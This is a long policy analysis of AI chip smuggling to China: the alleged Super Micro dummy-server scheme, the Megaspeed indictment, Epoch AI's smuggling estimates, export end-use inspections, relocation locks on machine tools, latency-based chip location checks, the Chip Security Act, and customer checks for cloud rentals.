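Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers had gone to China and the defendants had filled the warehouse with "dummy" servers, which were nonworking copies. They allegedly staged thousands of these over the whole scheme.

The Commerce Department later sent its own inspector. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer so they could move them, and put everything back in Super Micro's boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded them. According to AsiaOne, this happened in December 2025, and Sun allegedly lied to the Commerce officer during the inspection.

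Both visits relied on serial numbers and outward appearance, which can be faked for much less than the price of a server. An inspector who switched on a few machines at random would have found the dummies at once, and a location check built into the chips would have been even harder to pass with empty cases. Inspectors could also have arrived unannounced, because staging thousands of replicas takes time. But a firm that stores goods abroad can usually find a reason to delay a surprise visit, and a US official may need the host government's permission to make one.

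An inspection that misses diversion can do more harm than no inspection. Company-1 could have pointed to the August audit as evidence that its purchases were genuine, and Super Micro's compliance staff would have had less reason to question the next order.

### Megaspeed in the December indictment

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment that added Shao, a Chinese businessman, and connected the case to Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose missing chips Nvidia had been trying to count. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged for the servers to be shipped to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*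 (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), the case was apparently the first time American law enforcement had officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. Megaspeed is not a defendant, and has said it runs a lawful business and is conducting an internal inquiry.

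The Megaspeed case is useful to anyone designing buyer checks because it suggests how a flagged buyer can get around them. In late February 2025 the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't pass the company's checks, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which summarizes the indictment and agency reports. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead, and said in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If that is right, the hold did not stop Megaspeed from buying through another company.

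These allegations could be true even if Nvidia is right that it has now located substantially all of the chips Megaspeed was known to have imported. Chips ordered in the name of a Japanese company or one of Shao's firms wouldn't appear in Megaspeed's import records, so nobody counting Megaspeed's stock would notice they were missing.

Megaspeed's ultimate ownership is still unclear. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks through public records, traced a network of beneficial owners who may have ties to China. If its ultimate parent company were Chinese, Megaspeed would have needed licences for chips that it could otherwise buy freely in Singapore.

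### Small orders in public records

C4ADS also looked for restricted chips in Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. Its findings are much smaller in scale than the criminal cases but include more information about who uses the chips.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips came bundled into much larger contracts, through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. In trade data, C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, sent through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

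The average shipment was therefore worth about $270,000, and all 50 together come to around half a percent of what Company-1 allegedly bought. C4ADS is right that its totals almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and a competent smuggler would describe them as computer parts. The records do show that small-scale routes were operating alongside the billion-dollar one, and that some institutions with military ties were willing to have their purchases recorded.

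### Buying a banned chip in Shenzhen

China doesn't outlaw the resale of these chips, so dealers there can advertise them, sign contracts for them and talk to reporters about them. Gun traffickers and drug producers can't safely do these things.

In July 2024, according to Epoch AI, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online and spoke to 25 of them. The next month the New York Times counted nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and reached 11. Many sellers handled only dozens of chips a month, but one vendor told the Times that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. An advertisement doesn't prove that a shop has stock, and several shops may offer the same chips, so these counts are better evidence that a market existed than of its size.

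Epoch AI collected figures for a few large deals from press reports. The last two brokers appear under the names they gave reporters.

| Broker | Chips | Manufacturer's price | Resale price | Resale price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Zhou | About 2,000 | $50 million | $103 million | About $51,500 |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | About $47,900 |
| "William" | 2,400 | Not reported | $120 million | $50,000 |

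The mark-up was 106% in Zhou's deal but 28% in Mike's, well below the general range of 50% to 100% that Epoch AI suggests. The resale prices per chip are similar, and most of the difference in mark-up comes from the chips' original cost. Similar resale prices would make sense if Chinese buyers could compare offers and pushed sellers towards a common price, but three deals are too few to establish this.

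William's buyer was an electrical appliance company. The order was so large that it triggered a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed.

The market grew when legal supply shrank. The Financial Times reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips between April and July 2025, while the H20 was also banned. Epoch AI converts this to about 24,000 chips with the computing power of 44,000 H100s. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million. The chip most in demand was Nvidia's B200, which is newer and much faster than the H20 and had never been legal to export to China.

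Before the ban, Chinese companies had imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Some buyers who lost that source evidently turned to smuggled chips, and demand for them seems to have eased when Washington allowed H20 sales again. So the size of the grey market depends partly on what Nvidia can sell legally. Nobody has established whether the grey market recovered after Beijing restricted the H20.

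### Counting chips from both ends

For an estimate published in April 2026, Epoch AI's analysts estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two separate ways, once from chips leaving the lawful market and once from chips sold in China. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how much the results vary.

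At the export end, the analysts started with 12 alleged or reported cases from 2024 and 2025. Together these involve about 157,000 chips, with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), account for almost nine tenths of that computing power. The smallest case involves a college student with six chips. The analysts then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated reports and for chips that never arrived, and scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling.

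A rough version of the calculation uses the midpoint of each range. Taking three quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 80%, Epoch AI's central assumption for the accuracy of reports, leaves 153,000. If investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is four times that, or about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. (The two differ because the median of a simulation with lopsided inputs needn't match a calculation from their midpoints.)

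At the Chinese end, the calculation is

smuggled chips per year = number of vendors × chips per vendor ÷ share of chips sold through vendors

For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying 75 vendors by 1,600 chips each, values near the geometric midpoints of these ranges, gives 120,000 chips. If vendors handled 82% of the trade and end users arranged the rest themselves, the total is about 146,000. Epoch AI's simulation also covers 2025, for which it uses a wider range of vendor numbers and allows for a few very large vendors during the H20 ban. Its median for the two years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

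Epoch AI combined the two results, giving more weight to the one from the export end because court documents contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. By Epoch AI's numbers, China's legal imports and domestic production total roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so smuggled chips could make up from about a fifth to well over half of the country's total.

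The combined figure is closer to 700,000, even though the 530,000 estimate had more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging draws from two such distributions pulls the median up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which would be reasonable if the two counts were independent. But they share several reported cases and the same analysts' judgement, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

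### The detection rate

The table shows how the rough calculation for the export end changes when one assumption varies across Epoch AI's range and the others stay at their central values.

| Assumption | Range | Resulting estimate (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of smuggling detected | 80% to 10% | 190,000 to 1.5 million |
| Megaspeed chips diverted | None to 50,000 | 430,000 to 790,000 |
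| Super Micro servers diverted | $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion | 500,000 to 720,000 |
| Accuracy of reports | 61% to 94% | 470,000 to 720,000 |

The detection rate has by far the largest effect, changing the estimate by a factor of eight, while no other assumption changes it by as much as a factor of two. Epoch AI's methods note gives a narrower range for detection, 10% to 60%, with almost the same median. At the Chinese end, the weakest input is the number of chips per vendor, where the top of the range is nearly 60 times the bottom.

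Epoch AI has good reason to assume a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat smuggler can reveal years of earlier shipments, whereas a customs seizure reveals only one. The true rate could be even higher, since the 25% is a share of computing power, not of cases, and big schemes leave more witnesses and paperwork than small ones. If most of the undetected cases are closer in size to the college student's than to Super Micro's, their computing power may total less than three times that of the known cases.

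On the other hand, the public learns of cases late. BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the case became public, and there could be others like it. One more scheme of that size would raise the known total by half. Neither argument establishes the rate, and new cases could easily show that the borrowed figure of 25% is wrong.

The Megaspeed row has become harder to interpret since April. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate companies with separate suppliers, and counted only the chips that Nvidia couldn't find at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia has since said that it found nearly all of those chips, which would lower the estimate. The December indictment alleges that servers were bought for Megaspeed under other names, which would raise it, though the Super Micro figure may already include some of those servers.

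### Two earlier estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, used that figure as a starting point for 2025. The table compares their medians with Epoch AI's, using figures from Epoch AI's comparison.

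| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(The totals for both years are medians of combined simulations, so they don't equal the sum of the two years.)

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than CNAS's in chips but 47% higher in computing power, so about half of the gap in computing power comes from different assumptions about which chips people smuggled. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83% were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67%, with more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were B200s or the related B300s, each with roughly two and a half times the computing power of an H100. The Super Micro charges and the Financial Times' reporting support a large share of B200s,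 so Epoch AI's mix is probably better for that year.

The three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's builds on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took the structure and some of the numbers for its vendor calculation from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical vendor sells, all three are wrong in the same direction. Only the count from criminal cases doesn't depend on that guess, and it gives the lower of Epoch AI's two medians.

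### Nvidia's changing account

In spring 2026 Nvidia presented smuggling cases as evidence that its checks worked. Prosecutors had just charged three people over an alleged plan to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, Nvidia said that those behind the plan had not passed its checks and had received no chips from it. That was a fair point about one failed scheme, but it didn't address buyers who get Nvidia's chips from a server maker, as Company-1 allegedly did.

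By December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was more cautious. In his opening statement to two House committees on 1 December, he wrote that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". In his statement to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, he wrote only that he "did not believe" it was doing so and wanted to find out the truth. In *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, Hanson (2026) points out that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second statement. The indictment naming Megaspeed came five days after the Senate hearing.

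At that hearing, Huang also told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but that Nvidia had complied with the rules and was strengthening its safeguards, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Senators had a particular reason to press him about Megaspeed because he has acknowledged an affair with its former head, Alice Huang (no relation), whom some US officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The charges don't accuse Jensen Huang or Nvidia of taking part in the scheme, and the attorney general has said there is no evidence that he broke the law.

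According to Oreskovic, Huang's main defence was that the leaks probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". This fits reasonably well with the Super Micro case, where the chips allegedly passed from Nvidia to a server maker, then to Company-1, and then to brokers with customers in China. It fits Megaspeed less well, because press reports cited by Epoch AI suggest that Megaspeed bought some of its hardware directly from Nvidia. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, about four months after the server maker's compliance staff stopped dealing with it.

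## Checking where goods are after the sale

A no-sell list has no effect on the chips a customer already owns. All checks before a sale have this limit, because they establish only who the buyer is and what he seems to intend at the time, while a machine tool or an AI chip stays useful for years. An honest buyer can later go bankrupt, merge with another firm or get an offer of twice what he paid, and the goods may then pass to someone else. Gun tracing reveals such transfers, but only after police recover the gun. To detect them sooner, a government can send inspectors, or a maker can build a check into the product.

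### A visit from an export control officer

BIS calls its inspections of foreign buyers end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes how they work. Specialists search shipping and licence records for risky shipments. Once a supervisor approves a check, they notify the foreign government, the company or both, and ask the exporter for papers such as the invoice. An officer then visits the site, tries to account for the goods and recommends one of three ratings:

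- favourable, if the buyer is using the goods as the rules require
- unfavourable, if there are signs of diversion or another violation
- unverified, if the officer couldn't complete the check, for example because the company refused access or wasn't at its address.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) reported a total of just over 1,440 for 2024. The annual report doesn't give the share with bad results, but the audit gives results for 676 checks in 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. Officials rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

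BIS adds the last two groups and cites the total, almost 20%, as evidence that its checks work. But only 6% of the checks found signs of a violation. The other 14% found a closed door or an empty address, which is suspicious but doesn't show where the goods went. Neither figure is a leakage rate, because BIS picked these shipments for their apparent risk. It also didn't pick them very systematically. One specialist searched shipments from the past 12 months while another went back up to five years, and most of the specialists the auditors interviewed didn't know about or use the bureau's own targeting guidelines.

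The auditors also complained that BIS checks under 1% of the items exported each year. BIS replied that most American exports are outside its authority, and that many others, such as farm goods, aren't a security risk. That objection is fair, and the share of high-risk shipments checked would be a better measure. But when the auditors asked BIS to set a target for checking those shipments, it refused, arguing that a target would encourage rushed inspections. BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad during the period.

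An inspection also achieves little if nobody acts on the result. BIS is supposed to put the companies behind unverified checks on an internal watch list within days, but 15 of the 94 were never added, and one listing took 706 days. One company ignored the request for a visit and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended putting the company on the public Unverified List, which would have warned other exporters, but nobody nominated it.

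The State Department runs a similar programme for arms exports, called Blue Lantern. It closed more than 350 cases in the 2025 fiscal year and rated 27% of them unfavourable, according to *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The share was over a third the year before, according to the firm's *Defense export checks find continued problems*. These rates aren't directly comparable with BIS's 6%, because the State Department counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, while BIS would normally call it unverified. Refusals were the most common reason for an unfavourable rating in 2025, with 55 cases. BIS's 20% is therefore a fairer comparison, though it is still rough because the two agencies inspect different goods and choose their targets differently.

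Governments that buy American weapons can break the rules too. GAO found that, as of February 2025, the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 possible violations by foreign partners.

### How many items an inspector needs to see

An inspector can rarely examine everything a large buyer owns, but a small random sample can reveal a lot. Suppose a company has bought several thousand servers and 5% of them are gone. Each server the inspector picks has a 95% chance of being there, so the chance that all of n servers are there is 0.95ⁿ. For a 90% chance of finding at least one missing, the inspector needs

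1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.90, so n ≥ ln(0.10) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 44.9

or 45 servers. The answer is almost the same whether the company bought 2,000 servers or 20,000. The inspector must draw the sample from the seller's list of serial numbers and ask to see each one, because a sample of the servers in the building can't include any that have left it.

The calculation assumes that the inspector will notice any missing server he checks for. He may not if the company has put a convincing substitute in its place, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. The table shows the sample size needed for a 90% chance of detection, first if the inspector always notices and then if he spots only one substitute in ten.

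| Share of goods gone | Inspector always notices | Inspector spots one substitute in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 2,302 |
| 5% | 45 | 460 |
| 20% | 11 | 114 |
| 50% | 4 | 45 |

If an inspector cannot tell the servers that were sold from substitutes, no sample is large enough to reveal the diversion, even if every original is gone. Testing each item more carefully is therefore usually more useful than checking more items.

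### Machine tools that lock when moved

Several makers of machine tools fit a relocation detector, which stops the machine from working after someone moves it. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) warns owners that strong vibration can also trigger the detector. The German-Japanese maker DMG Mori uses satellite positioning to check a machine's location before unlocking it. According to the company's *Export Control*, an authorised employee first registers the coordinates of the planned site and the name of the colleague who will go there. That colleague then takes a position reading on site, which must match the registered coordinates.

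Buyers of Japanese machines often sign a promise not to resell them without consent. That promise is little use once the buyer no longer exists, and DMG Mori gives sales after a bankruptcy as one reason for its devices. If a machine has a lock, the next owner has to deal with the maker regardless of what the first owner promised.

The makers began doing this voluntarily. Marubeni Citizen-Cincom put detectors on machines bound for Asia in 2001 and made them standard on all new machines in April 2007, according to Vernyi, in *Machine Tools as WMDs*. American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* reports that Yamazaki Mazak then decided to fit them to every machine it made, though it admitted that some customers might be reluctant to buy.

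In 2014 Japan's trade ministry, METI, began requiring detectors on controlled machines that exporters sold to dealers as stock in certain countries. These sales are hard to check in advance because the machine may not have an end user yet. The rule opened up stock sales to China and India, but it also required detectors in countries where dealers had previously sold machines without them. In CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a letter to the ministry, an industry committee asked for an exemption for seven of those countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The committee reported that a detector could make a small lathe too expensive to compete, and that firms without a local service network had to send staff from Japan to enter the password.

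The committee also argued that the ministry should punish dealers who broke their promises instead of burdening honest ones. That would be fairer if the ministry could identify the offenders, but dealers' promises don't help it detect secret resales.

There is little evidence on how well the detectors work. Machine tools still accounted for almost all breaches of Japanese end-user promises in 2021, when the industry wrote to METI again (Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC, *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望*, 2021). The letter asked officials not to treat an unauthorised move as a breach if photographs showed that the detector had locked the machine, since a locked machine can't make weapons parts. This suggests that detectors don't stop people from moving machines but do sometimes stop them from using the machines afterwards, though there seems to be no public count of how often. METI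 later gave exporters an incentive to fit detectors by letting machines that have them go to some countries under a bulk licence, which covers many shipments at once (METI, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正*, 2025).

DMG Mori machines were apparently still being traded in Russia in 2024 (Grothe, 2024). The company denied any part in illegal exports but said it could not rule out that third parties had taken machines there. It added that it was fitting more relocation detectors (DMG Mori, 2024). If the traded machines were older ones without detectors, we can't tell from this case whether the detectors work.

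A lock's effectiveness also depends on the maker's decision to open it, and Haas supplied its unlock codes without adequately checking who owned the machines. A relocation lock has the advantage that the maker must make that decision again each time the machine moves.

### What a signal's delay reveals

An AI chip in a data centre normally has a network connection, so its maker could check its location without sending an inspector. In the usual design, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the signature. The signature identifies the chip, the new number shows that the reply wasn't prepared in advance, and the time the reply takes puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

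Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. Cables don't run in straight lines, and equipment along the route adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than that. A slow connection can make a chip fail the test even when it is where its owner says it is, but a chip 3,000 kilometres away can't respond over fibre in 10 milliseconds.

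Whether a reply time can rule out China depends on where the server is. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would rule out a data centre in China. The same reply to a server in Taipei would not, because the Chinese mainland is less than 200 kilometres away. A server in Taipei would need a round trip of under two milliseconds, which is possible only if the chip is close to it. Using several servers narrows the area further, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

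The check shows which region a chip is in, but not its address. It can't show who owns the chip, or who is using it over a network from another country. A missing reply is also hard to interpret, because the chip may be in China, broken, in storage or on a network that its owner has cut off from the internet for security. It is best treated as a reason to ask for an inspection. The check would still make inspections more useful, because officers could visit sites where chips had stopped replying instead of picking shipments from a spreadsheet.

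### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that its Fleet Intelligence software would become compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", companies such as Megaspeed that specialise in renting out AI computing power, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The software can track chips so that the US government can audit them. The requirement may not cover a firm that claims to want servers for its own use, as Company-1 allegedly did. It is also Nvidia's own policy, so the company could relax it, and Nvidia earns money from the customers it would be checking.

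The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. On 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill and sent it to the full House (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Lobby News' bill tracker *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the committee vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

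Since then, supporters have tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed this on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's was the last approval the plan needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, so the act was not yet law.

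Its effect would depend heavily on what the Commerce Department required. The draft allows for facility inspections, company attestations, or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation is a signed statement, much like the end-user statements that front companies already falsify, so a rule that accepted attestations alone would add little. Location signals would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the buyer's word.

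### Objections from the industry and from buyers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, recalls Nvidia responding "yeah, of course we can do this" when technical safeguards came up in private, though the company never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this. Still, its plan to require tracking software from some foreign customers makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, though "untested" is still fair for a system covering every exported chip.

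Security is a more serious worry. Any feature that answers outside messages gives attackers another target, and if it could also switch chips off, an attacker who took control of it might shut down a hospital's or a bank's computing. A location check doesn't need that power because it only has to reply to a short query, and a failed check could lead to a phone call or a visit. Machine-tool makers accept the greater risk of a lock, but a fault in a widely used chip could affect thousands of customers at once, whereas a locked lathe stops one workshop.

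The privacy risk depends largely on what the chip reports. A delay measurement shows only that a chip is within some hundreds of kilometres of a server, which is usually less than the seller already knows from the delivery address. Software that also reported how hard the chips were working, or what they were working on, could expose a customer's business. Lawmakers could address most of this concern by limiting what the maker may collect and who may see it.

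The public cost looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates federal spending of about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. That figure excludes what chipmakers and their customers would spend. A fixed cost per machine can matter a great deal for a cheap product, as the Japanese complaint about small lathes shows, but it should matter less for a chip that sells for $25,000 or more, especially if the check runs mostly in software.

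Foreign buyers may still dislike having an American company, and through it the American government, track their equipment, and some might choose a supplier from another country. Supporters reply that a seller who can show where its chips are should find it easier to get permission to export more of them. Three firms that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, made this case to congressional leaders and predicted faster approvals and larger sales, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC News report, *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). The firms acknowledged that they would profit from the act. Their prediction is plausible for countries where buyers already need a licence, because a reliable check could replace months of questions. Buyers who can import chips freely today would take on a new obligation with no obvious benefit.

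## Renting instead of buying: remote access and checks on cloud customers

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia while a company in China uses it over the internet. American rules generally allowed this kind of remote use until 19 November 2026. A new rule requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies, so some previously lawful rentals now count as diversion if they are unlicensed.

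A customer who rents chips sends a program and data to the data centre and downloads the results. When the customer is training an AI model, the result is the model itself, a large file of numbers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model called V3 in December 2024 with 671 billion of these numbers. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes, which takes about an hour and a half to download at one gigabit per second. A firm that rents chips for three months can therefore keep the model permanently, though it still needs chips to run it.

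### Why renting was legal

Export controls were written for things that move, such as machines, software and blueprints. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS also held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export, as long as the user couldn't download the software or get controlled technology through it. The controls on AI chips, introduced 13 years after the first opinion, left it in place.

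A company with a Chinese parent needed a licence to own the chips, even in Singapore. In May 2025 BIS also published a policy statement about training AI models for certain countries, along with warning signs for data centres and cloud providers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. But an ordinary Chinese company could usually rent the chips from a foreign owner without anyone applying for a licence.

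### Two arrangements in South-East Asia

Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). The data centre belonged to a third company, YTL. Renting the chips to Alibaba would generally have been lawful at the time, unless Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, in which case it could have been a serious violation.

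The Wall Street Journal described another arrangement in November 2025. An Indonesian telecoms company, Indosat, bought servers with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, and installed them in Jakarta for a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech. INF Tech could not lawfully have imported those chips, but it could use them without smuggling because Indosat could buy them openly and rent them out.

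### Straw customers

Suppose a firm in Singapore rents 5,000 chips in its own name and gives the passwords to a company in Beijing. The firm is a straw buyer in the usual sense if the data centre doesn't know that the Beijing company is the real customer, and would have refused to serve that company or needed a licence to do so. If the firm tells the data centre whom it is renting for, it is an agent. Before November 2026 most Chinese companies had little legal reason to hide their identity, so there was less demand for straw customers than there is now.

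A straw customer is in one way harder to catch than a chip smuggler, because no chips cross a border. There is no false label or warehouse to find, and no freight company whose staff might report it. Counting the chips won't expose the scheme either, since they are all still in place with the right serial numbers.

A straw gun buyer's part ends when he hands the pistol to a felon, but a straw cloud customer has to stay involved, because someone must pay the data centre every month and someone must log in. These payments and logins leave records. Morrison Foerster advises operators to log who used their systems, when and from where. A Chinese user can make the connection appear to come from Singapore, but that doesn't explain why a small consultancy needs thousands of chips.

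The data centre can also cut off access, which a gun dealer can't do after a sale. If an operator discovers a hidden customer three months into a one-year rental, the customer loses the remaining nine months of computing. Smuggled chips discovered after three months are usually already in China and will work for years. But cutting off access doesn't take back a model that the customer has already downloaded, so late discovery helps much less if the training run took only ten weeks.

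Governments can also order or encourage a cut-off. On 24 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. Tan reports that Malaysia responded by preparing a notice advising data centre operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Malaysia's trade ministry says one of the seven, an Indonesian subsidiary that BIS listed under Malaysia, doesn't operate there. Such a measure can work without anyone finding and recovering the chips, but the operators have to cooperate.

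### What banks have to ask

Banks have dealt with hidden customers for much longer than cloud providers have. Know-your-customer rules require them to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the account. In the United States, a rule that took effect in 2018 made banks identify one person who controls a company opening an account, and anyone who owns at least 25% of it. If five partners each owned 20%, the bank could therefore end up identifying only one of them, as the person in control.

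After opening an account, the bank must still watch for payments that don't fit the customer's business and report suspicious ones to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that once collected companies' ownership reports. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000. Splitting a deposit to avoid that report is a crime, even if the money was obtained legally.

These rules catch little of the money they target. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of illicit financial flows, probably about 0.2%. The figure isn't a failure rate for banks, since some criminals never use them and the rules may deter others from trying. It also doesn't show how many investigations bank records made possible. Still, it gives no reason to expect that collecting customers' names will stop most hidden use of chips.

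Some banks made little effort to monitor their customers. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Its automated monitoring had missed 92% of transaction volume over more than six years, and three money-laundering networks had moved over $670 million through its accounts. Banks, data centres and firms that set up shell companies all have a conflict of interest, because they earn money from the customers they are supposed to question. In the shell-company experiment, nearly half of the firms that replied asked for no proper identification.

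Bank records can nonetheless reveal things that a chip seller doesn't see. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people over ALX Solutions, a Californian company that allegedly sent AI chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. It had been formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the money came from companies in China and Hong Kong, including about $1 million from one of them, and not from the customers named on the export papers. A bank that compared the payments with the papers could have noticed the mismatch. (It would have had to ask for the papers.)

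### The 2024 proposal for cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar duties for American companies that rent out computing power, and for foreign firms that resell their services. Providers would have had to identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, record how those customers paid and which internet addresses they used, and certify their own compliance every year. They would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could then have restricted accounts linked to particular countries or people.

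The reporting duty departed more from ordinary customer checks. A provider can notice that a customer is training a very large model even if it is wrong about who owns that customer. A single agency receiving these reports might also have noticed a customer who was using several providers.

The proposal wouldn't have done much about Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought its own chips and rented them out, because Megaspeed was neither an American provider nor a reseller of one. A Chinese customer who didn't want to answer an American provider's questions could have rented from a foreign competitor.

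Comments closed in April 2024, and the Biden administration left office without finalising the rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty. The identification duty kept its legal basis because it rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021. In 2026, BIS took another approach and attached customer checks to the chips, which lets it reach foreign owners too.

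### Conditions on chips sold to China

BIS first did this in its January 2026 rule on selling H200s and similar chips to China. A licence requires companies to screen buyers and customers, maintain know-your-customer procedures, have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and show that the sale won't leave American customers short.

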